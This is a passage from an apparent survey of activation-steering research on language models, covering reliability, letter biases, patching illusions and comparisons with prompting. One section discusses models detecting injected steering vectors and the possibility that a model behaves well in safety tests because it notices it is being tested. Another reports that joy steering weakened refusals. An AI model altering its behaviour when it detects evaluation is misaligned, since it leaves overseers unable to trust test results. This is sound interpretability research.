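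Steerability varied widely across inputs for every behaviour. Every behaviour had some anti-steerable inputs, and in several datasets they made up almost half of the inputs. For the most steerable behaviours, such as willingness to accept a change to a neutral goal, steerability values formed one broad cluster around a positive median. Less steerable behaviours, such as the preference for a smaller reward now, more often had two clusters, one of which was negative in some datasets.

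### The bias towards answer letters

Some of this variation depended on which letter stood for the intended answer, even though Tan and colleagues had randomly assigned the letters A and B, and "Yes" and "No", to guard against this confound. The vector for accepting a neutral goal worked better when the intended answer was B, and a vector for self-awareness as a language model worked better when it was A. Most datasets with yes-or-no answers were easier to steer towards "Yes", though this also varied.

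The opening example shows how a letter bias can produce reversals. If a vector adds 1 to the log-odds of the behaviour and 2 to the log-odds of the letter B, the effect is +3 when B is the intended answer and −1 when A is. The average over a balanced set of questions is still +1. Tan and colleagues did not establish that this causes the reversals, and it is not obvious how a push towards one letter would remain after the balancing.

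The bias is separate from language models' tendency to prefer, for example, the first option. That tendency changes the constant c, and correcting for it does not change the slope. Letters and yes-or-no wording explained much of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others, so there are probably other biases that nobody has identified.

### Changed prompts

People often apply steering vectors under prompts that differ from those used to compute them. Tan and colleagues simulated this by adding instructions for or against the behaviour. For the dataset on whether a model believes humans are watching it, for example, they told the model "You believe you are being watched by humans", either in the system prompt or at the start of the user's message. In the hardest tests, they computed the vector with a system prompt that encouraged the behaviour and applied the vector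 where the user's message discouraged that behaviour, or the other way round.

Behaviours that were easy to steer under the original prompt mostly remained easy under a changed one. The rank correlation between the two was 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. A rank correlation compares only the order of the behaviours, however, and the effects were weaker on average under changed prompts, especially in Qwen. (In one dataset, on the belief that AI is not an existential threat, the encouraging and discouraging instructions appear to be swapped, but one dataset in 40 is unlikely to change the overall result.)

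The researchers measured how well a vector transfers to a new prompt by dividing its steerability under that prompt by the steerability of a vector computed under that prompt. This ratio tended to be lower when the original and new prompts made the unsteered model behave more differently, though the rank correlations were weak (−0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen). This pattern is inconvenient because people usually want to steer a model towards something it does not already do.

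Tests under changed prompts also provide evidence about the linear representation hypothesis. Any smooth function looks linear over a small enough range, so a vector that works only on inputs like those used to compute it is evidence only of local linearity. Tan and colleagues argue that the hypothesis requires one direction to represent the concept across all inputs. The partial transfer they found supports this stronger claim for some behaviours but not others.

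### The dataset matters more than the model

The same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models, even though the models differ in size, architecture and training data. The rank correlation between the two models' steerability scores was 0.77 under the original prompts and 0.59 under the changed ones. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B gave similar orderings. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset.

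They suggest several reasons why a behaviour might resist steering in every model. The questions could be too few or too poor, the models might not represent the behaviour linearly, or they might represent what a researcher regards as one behaviour as several. The experiment used only one dataset for each behaviour, so it cannot separate these explanations or show whether a behaviour is hard to steer or its questions are badly written.

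### Agreement and separation in the training data

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for properties of the activations that predict which behaviours are steerable. They computed CAA vectors for 36 of the behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 250 contrast pairs for each, then tested them on 500 further questions. At strength 1, the vectors shifted the model away from the intended behaviour on about a third of all inputs. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

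One predictor of whether steering works is how closely the contrast pairs' activation differences align. The steering vector is the average of these differences. Suppose one dataset gives the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), and another gives (1, 3) and (1, −3). Both have the steering vector (1, 0), but its cosine similarity with the individual differences is 0.98 in the first dataset and only 0.32 in the second, so it summarises the first dataset much better.

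Across the 36 behaviours, higher agreement went with larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the master's thesis of the paper's first author, Joschka Braun, gives more detail on the same experiments. The differences for individual pairs were about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours, and on average more than four times as long for the least steerable. The steering vector is shorter because it is the average of these differences, which partly cancel when they point in different directions. The differences within each dataset had similar lengths, so these ratios imply average cosine similarities with the steering vector of about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours, where the vector is still only a loose guide to a single pair, and less than 0.25 for the least steerable.

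Part of the link between agreement and effect size comes from the method. The researchers added each vector without rescaling it, so behaviours whose differences cancelled out were also steered less strongly. The link between agreement and the share of anti-steerable inputs is better evidence, because weaker steering would normally shrink an effect without reversing it.

The other predictor is how well the activations for the two answers separate along the steering vector. Braun and colleagues project both groups onto it and compute

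d' = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the groups' average projections and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d' is 4. For bell-shaped groups, only about 2% of the activations then lie on the wrong side of the midpoint. With standard deviations of 2, d' falls to 1 and about 31% lie on the wrong side. Higher values of d' also went with larger effects and fewer reversals.

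A linear probe can separate the two groups well even for a behaviour that the mean difference fails to steer. Braun's thesis reports that logistic regression separated the groups with little overlap even for hard-to-steer behaviours, although they overlapped considerably along the steering vector.

Both predictors had statistically significant correlations with steering success, so they could help researchers screen behaviours before steering. But they describe whole datasets and do not identify the inputs on which steering will shift behaviour the wrong way. Braun acknowledges that the correlations do not show that agreement or separation causes success. Both could arise because the model has a coherent linear representation of the behaviour, which nobody can yet observe or control directly. The paper and the thesis use the same model and questions, so neither independently confirms the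 other.

### Differences between model families

The finding that the dataset matters most comes from tests on a handful of models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods other than CAA on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had tried those methods on only a few models.

DoLa aims to make answers more factual without adding a vector. It uses the logit lens to compare next-token probabilities at the last layer with those at an earlier layer, and favours tokens whose probability has risen between the two. On multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, it raised accuracy from 26% to 32% in the first Llama 7B and from 23% to 26% in Pythia 6.9B. Accuracy did not change in five other models and fell in three, including from 44% to 39% in Qwen 2 72B. In the models examined, correct and incorrect answers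 became likely at about the same layer, so comparing layers gave little information about which answer was true.

The other two methods are closer to steering vectors. They replace the examples in a prompt, such as pairs of countries and capitals, with a vector meant to make the model perform the same task. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with examples, and the experimenter adds it to the residual stream on a prompt without any. A task vector is an activation from a prompt with examples, and the experimenter substitutes it for the activation at one layer on a prompt without any.

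Da Silva and colleagues compared both methods with ordinary five-example prompts on 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses and translation. The table shows the share of model–task combinations in which each method recovered at least a given fraction of the accuracy that the five-example prompts achieved.

| Method | 50% recovered | 75% recovered | 90% recovered | 100% recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
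| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, tuned settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Results varied between models that seemed alike. Post-training tended to make function vectors work better and task vectors work worse. The differences between models showed no clear link to the number of layers and attention heads, vocabulary size or other features of the architecture. Isolating a cause would require controlled training experiments, which the researchers could not run.

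This does not contradict the result of Tan and colleagues. A rank correlation compares only the order in which two models rank behaviours, so it can be high even if steering is much weaker in one of them. The methods and tasks also differed. Together, the results suggest that the choice of behaviour strongly affects how well CAA works in the models tested so far, and that success in one model family is weak evidence that it will work in another.

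### Model size

If steering becomes weaker as models grow, results from small open models would say less about the largest systems. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, applied CAA to the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 Chat. They steered one layer at a time and recorded how much the probability of the refusing answer changed. The largest change shrank as the models grew, and the researchers fitted the formula

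y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

where y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters in billions. It gives about 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B and 0.08 for the 70B, so nearly all of the decline happens between the two smaller models.

The formula has three constants and describes only three models, so a close fit doesn't test it. Refusal was the only behaviour tested, and larger models might need stronger steering. Ali and colleagues suggest trying larger vectors and steering at several layers next. Da Silva and colleagues found that task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven of the models they tested that had at least 13 billion parameters. Task vectors are a different method, but this result is a reason to doubt that steering generally becomes less effective as models get larger.

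### Off-target effects

A steering vector can produce the intended change in behaviour and still change something else. Goyal and Daumé separate three things that steering should leave intact: general abilities, behaviours related to the target, and those related behaviours on unfamiliar inputs. In their example, an experimenter steers a model to stop refusing harmless requests. A test of general knowledge covers only general abilities, so the experimenter also needs to check that the model still refuses harmful requests, including ones with unusual wording.

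In October 2024, Anthropic published an evaluation of steering with sparse autoencoder features in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model behind Golden Gate Claude. The researchers chose 29 features related to social bias and tested each one on two tests of bias, which covered 11 types, and two tests of general capability. Testing every feature on every type of bias can show, for example, whether a feature labelled as being about gender also changes answers about age.

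Steering worked within a limited range of strengths, which researchers called the "sweet spot". *Evaluation Feature Steering in LLMs*, a summary from the education company DAIR.AI, reports that some features had off-target effects, while a neutrality feature reduced nine kinds of bias without harming text quality.

Steering had similar side effects in other experiments. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that steering Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, towards refusal made it refuse more safe prompts and lowered its scores on standard benchmarks. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against stereotypes suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models. An overall bias score did not reveal this second effect, just as a good overall result can hide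 anti-steerable inputs.

### Whether better data would help

Many of these failures may come from how researchers compute and apply the vectors, but collecting more examples of the same kind is unlikely to help much. For most behaviours in Braun's thesis, vectors computed from 150 pairs were almost the same as those computed from 500, with cosine similarities above 0.95.

Changing the form of the training prompts did not help either. Braun and colleagues compared seven kinds of prompt, which differed in whether they included the answer letter, an instruction for or against the behaviour, and five worked examples. Vectors computed from different kinds often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. All seven kinds worked on average, but none was clearly best, and between 29% and 43% of inputs were anti-steerable for every kind.

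In this experiment, adding instructions made the differences between paired activations agree much more closely, probably because every pair in a dataset contained the same two contrasting instructions. But adding them did not make steering more reliable. Agreement helps to predict which behaviours steering will work for when the prompts have the same form, but raising agreement is not enough to make a vector reliable.

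The defence is stronger if "better data" includes removing unwanted components from the vector. The covariance filter described earlier, published in 2026, does this and improved average steering scores, but the average can rise even if just as many inputs move the wrong way. None of these studies rewrote the questions for the hardest behaviours from scratch, which would be the most direct test of whether poor questions cause the failures.

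### Whether tuning the layer and strength would help

Researchers often use one layer and one range of strengths for every behaviour, which could put some behaviours at a disadvantage. Tan and colleagues checked this by repeating the search for the best layer on their worst-performing datasets, and found the same best layer for almost all of them. Changing the range of strengths also did not change the overall pattern.

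Tuning had a much larger effect in the 2025 tests of function vectors. When Da Silva and colleagues searched over strengths and numbers of attention heads, the share of combinations that recovered 90% of the accuracy rose from 20% to 52% (see table). A failure at default settings is therefore poor evidence that a method cannot work in a given model. But in 24% of combinations, even the best settings did not recover half of the accuracy. Both tuned results are also optimistic, because they use the highest score from many settings.

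When steering has the opposite of its intended effect on some prompts but not others, changing the strength alone cannot fix the problem. In the opening example, doubling the strength changes the log-odds on the five anti-steerable questions by −2 instead of −1. A negative strength would correct those five but reverse the effect on the other five.

### Whether input-dependent steering would help

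A method that adapts the push to each input could in principle avoid this problem. Braun concludes in the thesis that hard-to-steer behaviours seem to need something more flexible than a fixed vector, but did not test such a method. In the 2026 experiments of Feng and colleagues, their proportional push did slightly better than a fixed vector, which is some direct evidence for this approach. But they found that gain on reasoning tests with correct answers rather than on traits such as corrigibility.

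Braun's thesis gives another reason to think that some failures are recoverable. Vectors from different training prompts had similar success across behaviours, but often differed in which inputs they steered well. For some pairs of prompt types, the inputs that one vector steered well tended to be those that the other steered badly. An input can therefore be anti-steerable with one vector and steerable with another for the same behaviour. Choosing a vector for each input might recover some of the reversed cases, if the experimenter could tell which vector to use before seeing the answer.

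## What a steering effect shows, and how steering compares with prompting and fine-tuning

When adding a vector changes a model's behaviour in a steering experiment, researchers often infer that the model uses that vector to represent a particular concept. For example, if adding a "fear" vector makes a model's advice more cautious, a researcher may conclude that the model represents fear along that direction and that this representation makes it cautious.

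The same result could have other explanations. Adding any vector of that size might make the advice more cautious, or this vector might directly raise the probability of cautious-sounding words. The vector might also work through a pathway that is inactive when the model runs normally, or contain a second concept, such as politeness, that causes the change. Each explanation needs its own control.

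### Random directions of equal length

Researchers repeat the experiment with random vectors of the same length, added at the same layer and tokens, to measure how much of the effect almost any vector of that length would produce. Suppose the fear vector raises the share of cautious answers from 40% to 60%, and random vectors raise it to 52% on average. Then only 8 of the 20 percentage points are specific to the fear vector, because random vectors produce the other 12.

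Random vectors are a weak control, though. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and later layers presumably respond most to changes along these high-variance directions. A random vector is spread across thousands of directions, most of them low-variance, whereas a vector computed from real text lies mostly along the high-variance ones. The vector from text could therefore have a larger effect than a random one without representing its concept. A stricter control uses random vectors with the same covariance as the activations, so that they also lie mostly along the high-variance directions.

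### Answer letters and output words

A vector computed from multiple-choice answers may favour an answer's letter instead of its meaning. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* by keeping the vector fixed and changing which answer each letter stood for. Their main dataset, NormBank, labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. They computed CAA vectors from prompts in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then reassigned the letters in the test questions. If A now means expected, a vector that represents expectedness should favour A, while one that represents the answer letter should still favour C.

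They ran the test on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, adding each vector about three-quarters of the way through the network. The table shows how much each vector changed the log-likelihood of the target answer relative to the contrasting answer, minus the average change from five random vectors of the same length.

| Meanings of A, B and C in the test | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
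|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The vectors favoured the original letter under every reassignment, and in two cases they moved the model away from the intended meaning. The meaning probably had some influence too. If a vector only raised one letter, lowered another by the same amount and left the third alone, its average shift towards the meaning would be zero when two letters swap, and minus half the letter shift when all three move. The measured shifts are all at or above those values.

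When Gao and colleagues replaced the option labels A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3, a vector that had steered the model towards C steered it towards Z or 3, though less strongly. The vectors therefore did more than raise the score of one token. An option's place in the series mattered more than its position on the page.

They also measured which directions the letter scores were most sensitive to, and split each vector into the part along those directions and the rest. The first part contained only 15.4% of the squared length but retained 96.3% of the letter effect, while the rest retained 1.0%. Removing the letter-sensitive part did not make the vectors follow the meaning better.

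These results vary with the setting. In a larger test that also changed the order of the options, Qwen 2.5 7B followed the meaning more than the letter. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the vectors again followed the letters on average, but on Social Chemistry 101, which rates everyday actions as bad, OK or good, they followed the meaning. Halfway through the network, the NormBank vectors also followed the meaning slightly more than the letter, and the letter effect became stronger only at later layers. Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13 of 32, so the letter effect may have influenced their results less.

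Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, found a similar problem with yes-or-no answers. They computed mean differences for personality traits in two ways. One used the activations on "Yes" or "No" when the model was asked whether a statement such as "I like to see the best in others" described it. The other used the activations on the statement itself. Across 14 models, they compared these vectors with four kinds of probe-based vector, also computed from the yes-or-no activations. In open-ended answers, the vectors from statements had the strongest effect in 89.5% of comparisons, and the mean differences from "Yes" and "No" in 1.2%. The probe-based vectors did no better, although the probes had classified held-out activations perfectly.

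Open-ended text is a better test than answer letters. Gao and colleagues applied the CAA vectors for Llama 2 to open questions and had three language models score the answers, with humans checking 180 of them. As in the original tests, the hallucination and sycophancy vectors increased those behaviours in written answers, while the refusal vector changed only the choice of letter. Open-ended text still leaves some doubt, because a scorer may count a few fear-related words as fear. If a fear vector changes a decision in text that never mentions fear, the effect is harder to explain as a preference for certain words.

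### Dormant pathways

A direction can change the output through a part of the network that has no role in the model's normal behaviour. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens in activation patching, a relative of steering. The experimenter runs the model on one input but replaces part of an activation with its value from another input. To patch along a unit vector v, one changes the projection on v and leaves everything else as it was:

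h' = h + (v · h_source − v · h)v

Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to the output. The hidden activation is (x, 0, x). The output is 0 times the first unit plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is connected but dormant, since it is always zero, so only the third carries the signal.

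Suppose the input is 1 and the experimenter patches in the value for an input of 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1. The two activations, (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), differ along this direction only because of the first unit, but the patch changes both of the first two units, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, even though the patch didn't change the third unit, which carries the signal.

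Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. In a typical test sentence, Mary and John go shopping, John then hands a drink to someone, and the model has to name that person. The answer is Mary, the name that has appeared only once. Earlier work had traced how attention heads pass along the position of the repeated name, and had found no significant role for the feed-forward block in layer 8. The researchers trained a direction inside that block to switch the answer. Patching along it cut the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds, by 46.7%.

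At least three-quarters of the dimensions inside that block have no effect on its output. When the researchers removed the part of the learned direction that lay in those dimensions, the effect fell to 13.5%. Patching the whole block instead of one direction raised the preference for the right name by 8%. The researchers also found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, which cannot represent anything the model has learned.

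A direction in the residual stream after the same layer passed these checks. Patching along it cut the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average. Patching along only the part of the direction that the relevant attention heads can read cut the preference by 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to the problem because every update to a token passes through it, so no signal can bypass the patch.

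### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and argue that such directions reveal how the network distributes information. They also argue that the test for illusions rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, the direction (0, 0, 1) picks out the unit that carries the signal, but it has a disconnected part, because raising the third unit by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. With that part removed, repeating the patch from 5 into 1 raises the output only to 1.8, so 80% of the effect is gone.

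That figure depends on the length of the vector that remains. Wu and colleagues used this vector at its reduced length and expected that rescaling it to length 1 would strengthen their case. In this network, rescaling gives the good direction its full effect, an output of 5. But it also gives 5 for the supposedly illusory direction (1, 1, 0), because the connected parts of the two directions differ only in length. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions here with either scaling.

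They object to the GPT-2 result because patching the feed-forward direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that a 50% cut in log-odds can be trivial, such as when it moves a probability from 50.5% to 50.25%. But in this experiment the model started with odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name, and a 46.7% cut in log-odds lowers those odds to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components contribute to this signal, so one of them can matter without changing the answer on its own.

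The reply is more convincing about a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. With so little data, it is easy to find a direction that forces the desired answer, so finding one is weak evidence of where the model stores the fact.

Ordinary steering vectors avoid part of this problem. A mean difference has no component along a direction in which the two groups of texts have the same average, so it cannot include a purely dormant direction. In the three-unit network, the mean difference between large and small inputs is proportional to (1, 0, 1), which does not change the second unit. Vectors that researchers find by optimising the output, as Subramani and colleagues did, can include dormant directions. A strong push with any vector can still take later layers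 into states they do not reach on normal text.

### Larger effects than the whole activation

A trained direction often has a larger effect than the complete activation that contains it. In GPT-2, patching the single residual-stream direction cut the preference for the right name by 140.7%, while patching the whole residual stream at the same point cut it by 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that a larger effect does not imply that the direction isolates the concept more cleanly. When an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. If one part has an effect of 3 and the whole has an effect of 1, the other parts must have a combined effect of about −2. Patching only the first part has a larger effect because it leaves out the parts that oppose it.

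In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B reads a film review and chooses between "terrible" and "great". Replacing the whole activation just before the output has exactly the same effect as replacing the review. A direction trained to produce the new answer has three times that effect. Across fourteen models, most of the excess disappeared when the same method trained the direction to match the effect of a different input instead of making the new answer as likely as possible. The excess therefore came largely from the training goal.

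Researchers compute a mean difference without using its effect on the output, so the method does not select for such an excess. But they usually choose the layer and strength that give the largest effect, which is a milder form of the same selection. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing learned directions with patching the whole activation. For a fear vector, this would mean replacing the activation with one from a frightening text. If steering has a much larger effect than this replacement, it is pushing the model further than the concept normally does.

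### Removing a direction as well as adding it

Adding v can show that a change along v is able to affect behaviour. It does not show that the behaviour depends on v when nobody is steering. Directional ablation tests this by removing the part of an activation that lies along the unit vector v:

h' = h − (v · h)v

In the three-unit network, adding to the second unit changes the output, but ablating it has no effect because it is already zero. Together, these results show that the unit is dormant.

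Ablation does not expose every misleading direction. If the experimenter ablates the misleading direction (1, 1, 0), the activation (x, 0, x) becomes (x/2, −x/2, x) and the output is zero for every input. This happens because the ablation pushes the dormant unit to a negative value that cancels the signal from the third unit, so the zero output does not prove that the network depends on the direction. For a direction inside a feed-forward block, researchers therefore also need to check how much of the effect relies on the disconnected part.

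Ablation can also miss a direction that matters. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by other researchers that normally inactive components can take over when an experimenter disables an earlier one. Behaviour that survives the ablation of v may therefore have depended on v beforehand.

### Several concepts in one vector

If a fear vector also contains politeness, it should affect polite behaviour that has nothing to do with fear. Researchers can test for this by measuring outcomes that the intended concept should not affect. But an unexpected side effect does not always mean the vector is contaminated, since the concept itself may have surprising effects in the model.

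*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) introduced PsySET, a benchmark for steering emotion and personality that includes tests of safety, truthfulness and fairness. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, steering towards joy made the model more likely to answer requests it should refuse and worsened its results on bias measures. Steering towards anger made it more toxic but slightly better at protecting private information. Steering towards either emotion made it less likely to correct false claims in a question.

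Prompting the model to be joyful also weakened its resistance to harmful requests. A flaw in the vector cannot explain this, so the weakness probably comes from how the model writes when it expresses joy. Comparing a vector's side effects with those of a prompt for the same concept can help show whether the vector is contaminated or the concept itself has wide effects. The comparison is imperfect because a prompt can bring in other concepts too.

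Personality traits also move together. When Blas and colleagues steered one of the "Big Five" traits, such as openness or agreeableness, scores for the others changed as well. In people, agreeableness tends to go with conscientiousness, and both with low neuroticism, while extraversion goes with openness. The models reproduced fewer than half of these relations, and no model reproduced all of them. Some spill-over is therefore to be expected from the traits themselves, but much of it did not follow the human pattern. (Their summary measure of spill-over averages correlations. It records how consistently the other traits moved with steering strength, and a tiny but steady change would score as highly as a large one.)

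### Models that detect an injected vector

In 2025, Jack Lindsey reported that Claude models could sometimes detect an injected vector and name its concept. Detection was unreliable, but it raises the possibility that a steered model changes its behaviour because it notices the intervention, whereas researchers usually assume that it responds only to the concept in the vector.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies the same ability in open models, chiefly Google's Gemma 3 27B. The researchers told the model that they might have injected a thought and asked whether it detected one. Using vectors for 500 concepts, they found moderate detection rates and no false alarms. Before post-training, the model claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not one had been injected. In another open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability to tell the difference first appeared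 after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

The researchers trace detection to features that respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress a default answer of "no". A single direction that pushes the model towards saying "yes" would not explain the results, because a vector and its exact opposite could not both trigger detection that way. For pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, the difference between the two vectors triggered detection in both directions 23.3% of the time.

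The ability to detect steering vectors may be stronger than it appears. Gemma detected 10.8% of vectors at a lower steering strength, but 63.8% after the researchers ablated the direction associated with refusing requests, though false alarms also rose from 0% to 7.3%. The researchers suggest that training models to deny having thoughts also suppresses accurate reports.

Fine-tuning can make models much more reliable at detecting steering. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to detect CAA vectors for 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, went from detecting 7.9% of the vectors to 95.5%, and named the right concept 71.2% of the time. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3%. None of the models reported a vector when there was none.

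Detecting steering did not help the models resist it. The researchers steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, and the trained versions gave the targeted wrong answer more often than the originals, by 4 to 25 percentage points. This is partly because strong steering made the original models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. Training also damaged the models more generally. Gemma 2 9B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%.

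Suppose a model cheats less on a programming task when steered with a "calm" vector. Calm may have reduced the cheating, or the model may have detected the steering and behaved as if it were being tested. Random vectors are a poor control for detection. Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that a trained Gemma model correctly ignored 94% of random vectors, and detected vectors from other methods only if they pointed in roughly the same direction as CAA vectors. A concept vector could therefore have a larger effect than random vectors purely because the model detects it and not them. A better control is a vector for an unrelated concept that the model detects about as often as the calm vector.

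So far this confound is only a possibility, since neither study shows a model changing its behaviour on a task because it has detected a vector. Ordinary models detect vectors only some of the time. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, they detected them less often and gave more false alarms when the prompt did not mention injected thoughts. The confound would matter more if later models detected steering more reliably, especially in safety tests where a model could gain from behaving well.

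### Prompting and fine-tuning on AxBench

Steering is an alternative to prompting as a way to control a model. *AxBench* (2025) compares methods of control on a large set of concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2. To create examples of a concept, a language model answers an instruction twice, once normally and once with the concept worked into the answer, even if the result is not fully coherent. Each method is then tested on whether it makes Gemma 2 work the concept into its answers to new instructions.

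A language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any rating is zero. The score therefore penalises both steering that is too weak to express the concept and steering so strong that the answer ignores the question.

Prompting scored best, followed by fine-tuning. Steering with the plain mean difference scored far below both, and steering with features from sparse autoencoders scored lower still. The last result was disappointing because researchers had hoped sparse autoencoders would provide ready-made directions for precise control.

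Later work has reduced the gap. The covariance filter described earlier improved considerably on the plain mean difference. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports that if labelled examples guide the choice and naming of features, sparse autoencoders can come close to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. This suggests that much of the original shortfall came from choosing unsuitable features or labelling them inaccurately. But relying on labelled examples removes some of the appeal of sparse autoencoders, which was mainly that they need no labelled examples of the concept.

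### Emotion and personality

Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning for up to eight emotions, including anger, fear and joy. The table gives representative results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. GPT-4o judged whether the text from the open-ended tasks expressed the target emotion. In the self-report, the steered model chose its current emotion from a list.

| Method | Open-ended success | Self-report success | Fluency (1–5) | Coherence (1–5) |
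|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with instructions only | 77.5% | 100% | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Prompt with examples | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Mean difference, two middle layers | 74.6% | 98.6% | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Probe vector, all layers, high strength | 92.4% | 33.8% | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| DPO | 57.8% | 34.0% | 4.5 | 3.8 |

Prompting with examples gave the best combination of success and text quality. One vector beat it on open-ended success, but only by making the text nearly incoherent. Adding a mean-difference vector at two middle layers did about as well as prompting without examples, with somewhat worse text, but gave more control over intensity. Raising the vector's strength made the emotion steadily stronger, whereas prompting for a slight or an intense emotion made little difference to how often the text expressed it. Human raters and GPT-4o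 ranked the methods in much the same order.

For personality, prompts were again the best method overall, though vectors sometimes matched them. On extraversion, a vector applied to only a few layers matched or beat the best prompt on two measures based on written answers. The prompt with examples pushed nearly every answer to the maximum score on one of these measures, leaving little room for different degrees of the trait.

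Blas and colleagues reached a different conclusion with a closely related method. Blas and Ferrara also worked on PsySET, so the two studies are not fully independent. The team suspected that earlier comparisons had tried too few steering strengths. For each trait, they averaged the activations on 500 statements that express it and, separately, on 500 that express its opposite, and defined one unit of strength as half the distance between the two averages. At every layer, they increased the strength one unit at a time until the text lost fluency.

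The score combines how far a method can raise each of the five traits and how far it can lower it. A model whose traits did not change at all would score 6, and the maximum is 10. The steering vectors beat an established prompting method in 11 of 14 models, for example by 9.1 to 8.7 in Llama 3.1 8B and by 8.5 to 7.3 in OLMo 3.1 32B. Prompting scored higher in two Gemma 3 models, and in the smallest Gemma model the vectors almost never worked. Combining the prompt with the vector was better than either alone in 13 of the 14 models.

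This result shows that an inadequate search can make steering look worse than it is, but the comparison was not entirely even. The researchers searched every layer and many strengths for the best vectors, but apparently did not search for better prompts in a similar way. The answers were also at most 64 tokens long, so the text had little room to deteriorate. The study did not repeat the earlier tests on emotion, which used different tasks. Whether prompting or steering is stronger therefore depends on the trait, the model and the effort put into each method.

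### Weak control can still be good evidence

Steering can be a useful causal test even when prompting controls the model better. A prompt changes activations at every layer and along many directions at once, so its effect does not reveal which of those changes mattered. Steering keeps the text the same and makes one known change to the activations. For example, adding a fear vector v might raise the share of cautious answers from 40% to 50%, while random vectors and vectors for unrelated concepts leave it at 40%. That would be evidence that the direction v affects caution. A prompt that raises the share to 90% would be the better tool for control, but it would not provide that evidence.

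A method that strongly controls a behaviour can still provide weak evidence about how the model normally produces it. Fine-tuning can build a mechanism that the original model did not have, and a steering direction trained for maximum effect can exploit a mechanism that the model does not normally use.

A large gap between the effects of prompting and steering counts against the stronger claim that v is the model's entire representation of the concept. The model may represent fear along several directions, or in a way that changes from token to token, and a constant vector would then capture only part of it. To measure that part, a researcher can give the model a frightening prompt, remove v from its activations (ablation) and see how much of the prompt's effect remains. If most of the extra caution caused by the prompt disappears, and the controls for ablation hold, the prompt works largely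 through v, even if adding v alone has a modest effect.

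## Earlier work on directions for sentiment, emotion and character traits

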